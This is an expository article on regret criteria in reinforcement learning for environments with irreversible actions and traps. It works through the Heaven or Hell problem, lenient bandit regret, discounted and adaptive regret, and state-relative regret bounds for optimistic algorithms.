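# Lenient regret criteria for reinforcement learning agents that cannot undo past actions

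## Regret, and actions that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an initially unknown environment. Researchers usually measure such an agent's performance by its regret, which is the reward it loses over some number of steps by not acting optimally from the start. An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step becomes negligible as the number of steps grows.

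That measure suits environments in which an agent can make up for any mistake later. It works poorly when some actions are irreversible, because a single early choice can permanently lower the reward available to the agent, whatever it learns afterwards. Some researchers have responded with lenient criteria, which compare the agent with alternatives that start from the state or history its own past choices produced. An agent can therefore make an irreversible mistake and still score perfectly, provided it does as well as possible from then on.

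### Agents, environments and value

In the standard model, an agent repeatedly takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets up this loop in its most general form. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns a probability to each action given each possible history, and an environment assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward given the history and the agent's action. This set-up does not guarantee that the agent will ever see the same situation twice, or that it can return to a place it has left.

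Most of the theory uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the observation is a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in state s₁. As long as it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes action b, it moves permanently to state s₂, where every action gives a reward of 0.

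To compare policies one has to add up rewards, and over an endless future the sum may be infinite. Theorists either stop counting at some step T or weight later rewards down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, from a given history onwards, is then

V = (1 − γ) · E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where E stands for the expected value, r₁ is the next reward, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie in that range. With γ = 0.99 the next 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the next 459 carry 99%. The number of steps that still count, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon.

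In Kosoy's example, the policy "always a" has value 1 in s₁, and every policy has value 0 in s₂. Suppose the agent instead explores by taking b with probability 1% at each step. With probability 0.99 it collects the current reward and stays in s₁, so its value there satisfies V = 0.99 × (0.01 + 0.99V), which gives V just under 0.50, about half the value of "always a". The value gap is the best achievable value from the current state or history minus the value of the agent's own policy from there. This gap is about 0.50 while the agent is in s₁. It is zero once the agent has fallen into s₂, because no policy earns anything there, and lenient criteria use this later gap.

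### Why slow-growing regret counts as learning

Write G(π, T) for the expected total reward, without discounting, that a policy π earns in its first T steps. Leike's definition of regret is

R(π, T) = max over π′ of G(π′, T) − G(π, T)

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of a comparator, which is a policy or set of policies. In ordinary regret, the comparator is the best policy for the true environment, followed from the first step. It is the best of all policies, including those that someone who knew the environment would choose, so ordinary regret is never negative.

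If regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T), then regret per step goes to zero and the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy. Bartlett and Tewari write in *REGAL* (2012) that such an algorithm is "indeed learning something useful". An agent whose regret is √T has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 units after a million, or 0.001 per step. An agent whose regret is T/2 loses half a unit per step however long it runs. An algorithm with o(T) regret is called a no-regret algorithm, and Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees o(T) regret on it.

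The guarantee has to cover the whole class of environments the agent might face, because in any single environment some policy has zero regret by luck. In Kosoy's example, "always a" has zero regret, though an agent that followed it would have learned nothing. The agent with 1% exploration has an expected total reward that never exceeds 99, so after 10,000 steps its regret is at least 9,901.

A target of sublinear regret allows an agent to make arbitrarily many mistakes, of any severity, as long as the average loss goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, infer that anyone who sets this target implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible. If one mistake can remove a fixed share of all future reward, that mistake alone keeps the average loss from going to zero.

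### Resets, return routes and traps

One way to limit the harm from mistakes is to restart the agent. In episodic learning, the environment returns to its starting condition after each episode of fixed length H. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) uses a construction to show how little a fatal action then matters in the long run. The agent begins each episode by choosing among d − 1 actions, only one of which is valid. Any other sends it to a "cemetery state", where it collects no reward until the episode ends. The paper proves that over T episodes every algorithm loses, in the worst case, at least (H/4) · min(T, d − 1). This lower bound stops growing after d − 1 episodes. A learner that tries the actions in turn enters the cemetery state at most d − 2 times, loses H each time, and then always takes the valid action.

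Without resets, the usual assumption is that the agent can always find its own way back. An MDP is communicating if for every pair of states some policy leads from one to the other. Its diameter D is the expected length of the hardest such journey, when the agent travels by the quickest policy. Bartlett and Tewari report a bound on regret for communicating MDPs, due to Auer and colleagues, of order D · S · √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, with S states and A actions. The diameter appears in it because a wrong turn costs at most the trip back. (If some trip is impossible, D is infinite and the bound is empty.)

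Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, constructs an algorithm whose expected regret over very long runs grows only as K · log T, where the constant K measures how hard the particular MDP is to learn and no reasonable algorithm can improve on it. Regret growing at this rate rises by about half between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000. The agent acts in one continuous run, with no restarts and no discounting. Boone also shows that in a communicating MDP, up to a bounded error, regret grows only on steps where the agent takes a suboptimal action.

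A multichain MDP may contain states to which the agent can never return, and the process can settle permanently in one of several regions. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) give the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back up, and they argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions has this structure. The best long-run average reward depends on where the agent starts, whereas in a communicating MDP it is the same for every starting state. Yu and Heidt give algorithms that find optimal policies for multichain MDPs, but the algorithms require advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. Their data may also have to come from a simulator or many separate runs, because one run may never visit all the parts of the state space that matter. These algorithms produce a good policy at the end of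 training, but an agent that gets only one run and has to live with the consequences needs a different approach.

An MDP can be non-communicating even when the agent can reverse every mistake. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) proves sublinear regret for an algorithm that handles multichain MDPs with no prior knowledge. It assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so every mistake is reversible. The paper addresses state spaces that contain configurations no policy can reach, such as impossible combinations of speed and position for a car on a hill. An algorithm that is optimistic about unseen states can waste time trying to reach them.

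A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which far less reward is available than elsewhere. An irreversible move into a better region is harmless, so it does not lead to a trap. Kosoy characterises a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. In her example, s₂ is a trap, and an agent that knew this would never take action b.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

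The problem arises when the agent does not know which action leads to the trap. The simplest example is now called "Heaven or Hell". Leike credits it to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, but an earlier version appears in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, from 2000.

There are two possible environments, μ₁ and μ₂, and two actions, α and β. In μ₁, taking α first leads permanently to hell, where the reward is 0 at every step, and taking β first leads permanently to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step. In μ₂, α leads to heaven and β leads to hell. The best policy for either environment earns a total reward of T over T steps.

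For any policy, let p be the probability that it takes α at the first step. The policy's expected total reward in each environment depends only on p, since no later action affects any reward. The value of p is the same in both environments, because the agent has not yet observed anything that could distinguish them. In μ₁ the agent reaches heaven with probability 1 − p, so its expected total reward is (1 − p)T and its regret is pT. In μ₂ its expected total reward is pT and its regret is (1 − p)T.

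| First action | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α for certain | T | 0 |
| β for certain | 0 | T |
| α with probability p | pT | (1 − p)T |

The two regrets sum to T for every p, so every policy has regret of at least T/2 in one of the two environments. Worst-case regret therefore grows at least linearly in T. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly T/2 in both environments, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. No algorithm is no-regret on this class of two small, deterministic environments, or on any larger class that contains them.

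More memory or computing power would not help, because the agent already learns with certainty which environment it is in from its first reward. If it has landed in hell, it never takes another suboptimal action, since all actions there are equally good, but its regret still rises by 1 at every step. Boone's result excludes this separation between regret and suboptimal actions for communicating MDPs. Partial knowledge only reduces the rate at which expected regret grows. For example, an agent that rightly assigns probability 1% to μ₁ and 99% to μ₂ should take α, and its expected regret is then T/100, which is still linear in T.

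Refusing to explore keeps an agent safe, but in general it does not guarantee low regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*: an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. In a numerical variant of the example, a safe action gives reward 1/2 and changes nothing, while an untried action leads forever to reward 1 in one environment and forever to reward 0 in the other. Suppose the agent takes the safe action before trying the other at step τ. In the first environment, it loses 1/2 on each of the τ − 1 steps it waited. In the second, it loses 1/2 on each of the remaining T − τ + 1 steps. The two regrets sum to T/2 for every τ, and also if the agent never tries the action, so at least one of them is T/4 or more.

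### Ways out, and the one that changes the comparison

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that theorists have used to obtain positive results. One can assume that errors are recoverable, through periodic resets, a communicating MDP, or a weaker condition under which an agent that switches late to the optimal policy loses little. This assumption fails for a robotic vehicle, for example, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. One can give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact set of actions that cause catastrophe or a policy that is certain to be safe. One can let it ask for help from a mentor, who shows or takes an action in the current state, so that the agent need not try dangerous actions to learn about them. Or one can leave the environment and the agent's knowledge as they are and change what regret compares. Bartlett and Tewari alluded to this last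 possibility when they restricted their own work to MDPs without traps. "Unless we modify our criterion", they wrote, regret guarantees for general MDPs are out of the question, since the agent might find itself in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

Hutter modified the criterion in the same passage that introduced heaven and hell. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposes keeping to the history that the agent itself has produced and checking at each step whether its action differs from the one a fully informed agent would take at that point. The agent succeeds if the number of differing actions, divided by the number of steps, goes to zero. The wrong first move then counts as one wrong decision rather than a loss of T units of reward, and one decision in T steps is a vanishing fraction as T grows. Hutter defended this as fair,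 because nobody should take much blame for a single bad choice made without the information needed to make a good one. That seems right as a judgement of the agent's competence, but the agent still loses the reward.

Kosoy describes a version that measures reward instead of counting decisions. The timeline is divided into episodes, with no reset between them. The regret for an episode is how much more reward the agent would expect in it if it had behaved the same way in all earlier episodes but followed the optimal policy in this one. Suppose an agent goes to hell at its first step and runs for 10,000 steps, in episodes of 100. In the first episode, it earns 100 units less than the optimal policy would. In each of the other 99 episodes, the optimal policy would also start in hell and earn nothing, so the regret is zero. The total is 100, compared with an ordinary regret of 10,000, and it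 stays at 100 however long the agent runs. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret in this sense, for sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

Plaut and colleagues call this approach "defining regret relative to prior errors". It permits catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as possible from then on. It compares the agent with a reference policy on the sequence of states the agent visited, and ignores whether the reference policy would have led to better states. An agent that enters hell therefore counts as a success, since every action there is equivalent and the agent obtains the "optimal" reward on all future steps. Plaut and colleagues class this as a less obvious way of assuming that all errors are recoverable. That classification is disputable, because the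 approach changes how the agent is judged without making the environment any less irreversible. The following sections examine how each criterion of this kind defines its comparison, which algorithms satisfy it, and what behaviour it rewards.

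## Forgiving small gaps, old losses or old choices

Researchers have relaxed regret by ignoring small shortfalls, by counting old losses less than recent ones, and by starting the comparator from the agent's present state, whatever choices led there. These changes are easy to confuse, but only the third helps an agent that has made an irreversible mistake.

The Heaven or Hell problem can be used to test a relaxed regret criterion. One first action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, but the agent is not told which is which. Let C be the total regret, under the criterion being tested, of an agent that goes to hell and stays there until step T. An agent in heaven has zero regret, so every policy has expected regret of at least C/2 in one of the two possible environments. Under ordinary regret, C equals T, the most that any agent could lose, so this lower bound is T/2.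 A relaxed criterion avoids the problem only if C becomes a negligible share of T as T grows.

### Ignoring small gaps

The term "lenient regret" comes from *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis and Mannor, 2020). A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with K actions, called arms. At each step the agent pulls one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. Pulling an arm does not change the options available at the next step. The gap of arm a is Δ_a = μ* − μ_a, where μ_a is the arm's mean reward and μ* is the mean reward of the best arm. Ordinary regret is the expected sum of the gaps of the arms pulled.

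Merlis and Mannor considered problems where most arms are nearly as good as the best and a few are terrible. Finding a good arm is then easy, but an algorithm that aims for low ordinary regret must also identify the best one, so it explores far more than the user needs. Their example is a restaurant recommender. Most people hardly notice the difference between two good restaurants, but they mind being sent to a bad one.

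Their criterion applies a gap function f to each gap. This function is zero for every gap up to a chosen tolerance ε and positive for every larger gap. Lenient regret is then

R_f(T) = E[f(Δ₁) + f(Δ₂) + … + f(Δ_T)]

where Δ_t is the gap of the arm pulled at step t. Merlis and Mannor give three examples of f for gaps above ε: the excess Δ − ε, the full gap Δ, or simply 1, which makes R_f the expected number of bad pulls. If one averages that last version over all tolerances between 0 and 1, the result is ordinary regret.

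A tolerance reduces the need to explore. Under ordinary regret, the agent has to keep testing an arm that looks bad in case it is really the best. Under lenient regret, it only has to rule out that the arm beats the best of the others by more than ε. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, Merlis and Mannor prove that any algorithm that does well on all such bandits must, over long runs, pull a bad arm at least about ln T / d(μ_a, μ* + ε) times. Here

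d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how easily data distinguish a success rate of p from one of q. With a best arm at 0.5 and a bad arm at 0.2, the minimum is about 5.2 ln T pulls under ordinary regret and 1.9 ln T with ε = 0.2. At T = 10,000 that is roughly 48 pulls against 17.

Merlis and Mannor's algorithm, ε-Thompson sampling, comes close to this minimum. Standard Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the mean of each arm, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets pulled again. In ε-Thompson sampling, an arm whose average reward so far is at most 1 − ε gets a draw from a distribution squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 − ε. An arm whose average exceeds 1 − ε is scored by that average, with no random draw, so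 it outranks every arm below the threshold.

If the best arm's mean exceeds 1 − ε, the algorithm's lenient regret stays below a constant that depends on the arms and on ε but not on how long the algorithm runs. No mean can exceed 1, so no arm can beat an arm above this threshold by more than ε, and the agent can stop exploring once it has found one. Every arm that incurs lenient regret has a mean below 1 − ε, so its observed average can exceed the threshold only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the pulls accumulate. For an arm with mean 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the expected number of pulls made while its average is above 0.8 is at most 11. The expected number of steps that the best arm's average spends below the threshold is also finite.

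Minimizing lenient regret can increase ordinary regret. Merlis and Mannor ran simulations with ε = 0.2 in which the best arm had mean 0.9 and the runner-up 0.85. The ordinary regret of ε-Thompson sampling grew linearly because, in some runs, the runner-up's average crossed the threshold while the best arm's was still below it, and the algorithm pulled only the runner-up from then on. Those runs lose 0.05 per step, which lenient regret doesn't count because the gap is smaller than ε.

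In a bandit, an agent that pulls an arm worth 0 can pull one worth 1 at the next step. Applying a gap function to Heaven or Hell requires extending the definition to an environment with states. If the comparator is still the best policy followed from the first step, it earns 1 at every step while the agent in hell earns 0, so the gap is always 1. For any ε below 1, each step adds 1 to C if f counts bad steps or full gaps, and 1 − ε if f counts only the excess. C is then T or (1 − ε)T, the largest value possible under either criterion. A trap could fall within the tolerance only if it lowered reward by at most ε per step, and traps are a problem because they lower it by much more.

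### Counting old losses less

Another group of criteria comes from online learning in changing environments. At each step t the learner chooses a decision w_t and then suffers a loss ℓ_t(w_t), where the function ℓ_t may differ from one step to the next. The usual benchmark is the fixed decision w with the lowest total loss. If conditions have changed, losses from long ago may tell us little about how well the learner is doing now. Discounted regret gives them less weight:

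D(T, λ) = Σ λ^(T−t) ℓ_t(w_t) − min over w of Σ λ^(T−t) ℓ_t(w)

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and works in the opposite direction from γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, describe λ as the degree of forgetting and put the effective window at 1/(1 − λ) steps. For convex losses, they prove that gradient descent with a suitable constant step size keeps discounted regret to the order of 1/√(1 − λ), regardless of T. With λ = 0.99 the window is 100 steps and the guarantee is of order 10.

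One can also measure regret over a stretch of consecutive steps and ignore everything before it. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, define adaptive regret as the worst such figure:

max over all intervals [r, s] of { Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min over w of Σ ℓ_t(w) }

where both sums run from t = r to s and each interval has its own best decision w. In their example, the learner picks a number between −1 and 1 and pays the squared distance to a target, which is 1 for the first half of the run and −1 for the second. A standard algorithm plays the average of the targets so far. After the switch, its decision drifts from 1 down to 0 and never gets near −1. It loses about T in the second half, where −1 would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is nevertheless small, because the best fixed decision for the whole run is 0, which also loses T.

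Hazan and Seshadhri's solution runs many copies of an ordinary learner, each started at a different step and using only data from then on. The algorithm combines their decisions and gives more weight to copies with low losses. It retires most copies on a schedule, so only about log T are active at once. Its adaptive regret grows no faster than log² T for a class of curved losses that includes those used in portfolio selection.

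Adaptive regret is stricter than ordinary regret because the whole run is among the intervals it covers. It becomes more lenient only if we count just the recent intervals. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, prove that discounted regret against any fixed decision equals a weighted average of the regrets over the last step, the last two steps, and so on back to the start. An algorithm with low regret on every interval therefore has low discounted regret for every discount factor λ at once.

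A learner can have low regret on every interval and still fall behind a moving benchmark. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct cases in which a learner's regret on every interval grows at the best achievable rate, about the square root of the interval's length, but its regret against a benchmark that moves a total distance of 1 is on the order of T^(3/5). Other algorithms keep that regret to about √T.

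In all these results, the learner's earlier decisions do not affect the loss functions it faces later, so the results leave open which losses a comparator would face in an environment with states. Control theorists have had to settle this. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) notes that each decision changes the state from which later decisions start, and it evaluates a comparator policy on the states and costs that policy would have produced from the same initial state. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) similarly uses the states that would have followed if the comparator had been in use "from the beginning of time". In *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics*, Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan (2020) use the same kind of comparator for interval regret. Even when the interval begins late in the run, they evaluate the comparator on the states it would have reached.

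In Heaven or Hell, such a comparator has been in heaven since the start. The agent's old losses fade, but at every step it incurs a new loss of 1 at full weight. Its discounted regret is

C = 1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1) = (1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ)

which is practically 100 for λ = 0.99 and T = 10,000. This figure has a ceiling, but only because the window is limited, and no agent could do worse. Over the last 100 steps, the agent's undiscounted regret is also 100, again the maximum.

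Gradu and colleagues obtain low regret against this comparator, but they assume that the effect of past actions fades geometrically. If the effect shrinks by 10% per step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, and the agent's state is then almost the same as if it had followed the rival policy all along. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) keeps this assumption and extends the approach to systems with unknown dynamics. Neither guarantee applies in hell, where the effect of the first action never fades.

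### Taking old choices as given

An economic model by Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009), in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, combines forgetting with a comparator that starts from the present, which makes it a useful case for telling the two apart. At each step an agent chooses an action and "Nature" produces an outcome, such as sun or rain, and the two together determine the payoff. N experts each recommend an action. The agent weights future payoffs by a discount factor δ, and U(π | h) denotes the expected discounted value of following policy π after history h. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk call a policy p sequentially ε-optimal if

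U(p | h) ≥ U(pʲ | h) − ε

for every history h, every expert j with policy pʲ, and every way that Nature might behave. The agent must therefore do nearly as well as the best expert from every point onwards, including points it reached by mistake.

Their algorithm scores each expert on past payoffs, with weight α^k on a payoff from k steps ago, and scores the agent in the same way. The agent follows only experts who outscore it, with probability proportional to the difference. The rate of forgetting, 1 − α, can be too low or too high. After 1,000 days of sun, an agent that weights all days equally goes on forecasting sun through about 1,000 days of unbroken rain. An agent that forgets too quickly forecasts rain after a short run of rain, even where two days in three are sunny. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that the best rate is about ½√(1 − δ) for a patient agent. With two experts and δ = 0.999999,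 the agent looks about a million steps ahead but remembers only about 1,900, and it comes within 0.065 of the better expert on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The later journal version, *Dynamic benchmark targeting* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), concludes that "it can be optimal to forget".

The forgetting, however, is part of the algorithm, and the criterion itself does not discount the past. The criterion is lenient because each comparison starts from the history the agent has reached. After a wrong first move in Heaven or Hell, the experts' future payoffs are zero, like the agent's, so the agent meets the condition with ε = 0.

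The theorem covers a Nature that reacts to the agent's actions, even though the definition would still seem impossible to satisfy at the first step, before any mistake, because an expert who recommends the right action would go to heaven. This is possible because the proof scores every expert on the outcomes that actually occurred, as external regret does, so an expert who would have gone to heaven is scored on the outcomes the agent met in hell.

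For Markov decision processes, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a formula that starts the comparator from the agent's current state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for environments that change over time:

E[Σ (r(s_t, a*_t) − r(s_t, a_t))]

Here s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_t is its action, and a*_t is the action that the best policy from s_t would take. Other versions compare the value of all future rewards instead of just the next reward. In Heaven or Hell, the difference is 1 when the agent takes the wrong first action. From the second step on, the difference is zero because s_t is hell, where both actions earn 0.

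The table gives C for each criterion after 10,000 steps and the largest value any agent could incur in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Criterion | C after T steps | C for T = 10,000 | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | T | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Excess of each gap over ε = 0.2 | (1 − ε)T | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Full gaps, if above ε = 0.2 | T | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Discounted regret, λ = 0.99, comparator in heaven | (1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ) | 100 | 100 |
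| Last 100 steps, comparator in heaven | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Comparator starts from the agent's current state | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

For irreversible actions, the leniency that matters is where the comparator starts. Tolerating small gaps or shortening the memory does not change the agent's position relative to the maximum, but moving the comparator into the agent's current state reduces C to 1 for every T. An agent that chooses its first action by a coin toss then has expected regret of 1/2 in both environments, however long it runs, compared with T/2 under ordinary regret.

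## Regret measured on the states the agent actually visits

A comparator that starts from the agent's current state can be evaluated on the next reward alone or on all future rewards. Most of the theory uses all future rewards. At each step, theorists subtract the value of what the agent will actually do from the best value achievable from the current state, and they add up these differences over the run. They have proved guarantees for this sum in every finite MDP, including those with traps. This is possible because one fatal step adds only a limited amount to the total, however long the run.

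### Two ways of adding up the shortfall

He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, consider an agent that lives through one unbroken run of T steps, and define its regret as

Σ [V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t)]

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. Here s_t is the state at step t, V*(s_t) is the best achievable expected discounted reward from that state, and V^π(s_t) is what the agent's own algorithm will earn from there, given its history. Each term is a value gap. He and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ that keeps values between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 1 has the value 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent's value includes the effects of its future learning. If it is about to correct a mistake, its gap is already small.

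Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, use the rewards the agent really receives instead of its expected future ones. Their measure, γ-regret, is

Σ [(1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r_t]

where r_t is the reward at step t. Multiplying V* by 1 − γ turns it into a rate per step, which serves as the target for that step's reward. A single term can be negative. If the best plan from some state earns 1 now and nothing afterwards, the target is 0.01, and an agent that follows the plan beats it by 0.99.

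Liu and Su wanted a measure that suits agents with limited time. In their example, a chain of N states separates a region with rewards between 0 and 1 from a region with rewards between 2 and 3, and the agent loses 1 in every state of the chain. An agent in the first region should cross if it has far more than N steps left and stay if it has N or fewer. The usual benchmark would compare the agent with a policy that runs forever, even when the agent has too little time to benefit from crossing. In γ-regret, the discount factor sets the comparator's planning horizon.

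As γ approaches 1, γ-regret becomes

Σ [ρ*(s_t) − r_t]

where ρ*(s) is the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve from state s. In a communicating MDP, the sum is the standard regret for undiscounted problems. In a multichain MDP, the target changes with the state. It is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, so an agent in hell meets its target by earning nothing. The leniency towards past mistakes therefore does not come from discounting, and it remains when the comparator is infinitely patient.

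The two sums differ by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), because value gaps count the same reward many times. A reward at step u enters the agent's value at step u with weight 1, at step u − 1 with weight γ, at step u − 2 with weight γ², and so on. These weights add up to nearly 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the summed values count each reward about 100 times, while γ-regret counts it once. Liu and Su make the relation exact. Let Δ_t be the value gap at step t, computed with the discounted rewards that the agent actually goes on to receive. Then

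(1 − γ) Σ Δ_t − 1/(1 − γ) ≤ γ-regret ≤ (1 − γ) Σ Δ_t + 1/(1 − γ)

The slack on either side comes from the two ends of the run, because the earliest rewards have few steps before them and the last values include rewards from after step T. He and colleagues call the definitions equivalent up to the factor 1 − γ. That is reasonable for sums that grow with T, since the slack is then negligible, but the slack can exceed the entire γ-regret of an agent that makes a single mistake.

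### The cost of one fatal step

In Kosoy's two-state example, action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in s₁, while action b gives no reward and moves it permanently to hell. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000,000, an agent that takes b at step one never receives any reward, so its ordinary regret is 1,000,000. Its value gap is 100 − 0 = 100 at step one and zero from step two onwards, so the gaps sum to 100. Its γ-regret is 0.01 × 100 − 0 = 1 at step one and does not change after that.

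Now suppose that the agent takes a at every step before step τ, earning 1 each time, and that its policy then takes b at step τ. When the fall is k steps away, the agent will still collect k rewards, worth (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Its value gap is therefore γ^k/(1 − γ). The gap opens well before the fall, because the agent's value at each step already includes the fall to come. Adding up the gaps from step 1 to step τ gives

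(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ)²

which approaches 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000, and does not depend on T. The table also includes the agent with 1% exploration, whose gap is about 50 on this scale during the 100 steps that it spends in s₁ on average.

| When the agent takes b | Ordinary regret | Summed value gaps | γ-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Step 100 | 999,901 | 6,340 | 1 |
| Step 1,000 | 999,001 | 10,000 | 1 |
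| Step 500,000 | 500,001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| With probability 1% at each step (expected values) | 999,901 | 5,025 | 1 |
| Largest possible in any environment | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A fall late in the run costs 100 times as much in summed gaps as a fall at step one, although the agent loses less reward. Even so, it uses up only 0.01% of the possible range. In general, the share is the effective horizon divided by T, so a fatal step registers only if the agent looks ahead over a good part of its entire run. With γ = 0.999, a late fall costs 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,000,000,000. The γ-regret is 1 in every case, because the agent meets its target exactly at every step except the one where it falls. (Multiplying the 10,000 by 1 − γ gives 100, and the difference from 1 is just within Liu and Su's slack of 100.)

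The result also depends on which policy represents the agent. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, evaluate the policy in use at step t as if the agent would follow it forever. They expect this to give a larger regret than He and colleagues' definition, since an agent normally improves and this evaluation ignores later improvement. For an agent that gets worse, Ji and Li's definition gives the smaller regret. Before step τ, the current policy is "always a", which has no gap, so a fall at step 500,000 adds only 100 to the regret under their definition.

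### How optimistic algorithms keep the sums small

Most algorithms that control these sums use optimism in the face of uncertainty. They estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Every estimate starts at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. An action therefore has a high estimate either because it is good or because the agent has not tried it often enough to find out otherwise.

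Liu and Su's algorithm is a form of double Q-learning. It keeps two tables of estimates and alternates between them. At each step the agent chooses an action from one table and then moves that table's estimate towards

reward + bonus + γ × (highest estimate for the next state in the other table)

The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the algorithm has updated that entry. It compensates for the chance that the first few outcomes were unlucky.

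UCBVI-γ, the algorithm of He and colleagues, also builds a model of the environment by counting how often each action led from one state to another. After every step it computes, for each state and action, the reward plus γ times the average estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus. It keeps the lower of this result and the old estimate, so the estimates never rise.

The proof that such an algorithm has a small sum of value gaps has three main steps. First, the bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, no estimate ever drops below the true optimal value. If V_t(s) is the agent's highest estimate in state s, then

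V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) ≤ V_t(s_t) − V^π(s_t)

The left side depends on the unknown optimal policy, but the right side is only the amount by which the agent overestimates its own future return, and experience corrects that overestimate.

Second, the overestimate at step t is the sum of a one-step error about what happens at that step, γ times the overestimate at step t + 1, and random noise that largely averages out. Let R′ be the sum of all overestimates and E the sum of all one-step errors. Leaving out small terms, R′ ≤ E + γR′, so R′ ≤ E/(1 − γ).

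Third, the one-step error for an action that the agent has already tried n times in that state is at most about c/√n for some constant c. Over n tries the errors add up to at most 2c√n, since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is below 2√n. There are SA state-action pairs, and their tries add up to T. The total is largest if the agent spreads its tries evenly across the pairs, which gives 2c√(SAT). The sum of value gaps is therefore at most of order √(SAT) times some power of 1/(1 − γ).

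This argument does not require the agent to return to a state it has left. The sum has one term per step, for the agent's current state, so a region the agent can no longer reach adds no further terms, however wrong the estimates for that region are. In a trap, the agent soon has accurate estimates for the few states it can still reach. Each gap is at most 1/(1 − γ), and this limit plays the role that the diameter plays in the bound for communicating MDPs. The argument does require a finite number of states, and it fails in environments where no situation ever recurs.

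Liu and Su prove a bound on their algorithm's γ-regret of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, which corresponds to √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^2.5 for summed value gaps. He and colleagues, working from an earlier version of that paper, reduce the second figure to √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 by using a more precise bonus. Liu and Su's bonus allows for the largest possible variation in the value of the next state, whereas the bonus in He and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-γ, depends on how much that value has varied in the agent's data. He and colleagues show that the total variance over a run is of order T/(1 − γ), while assuming the worst case at every step would give T/(1 − γ)².

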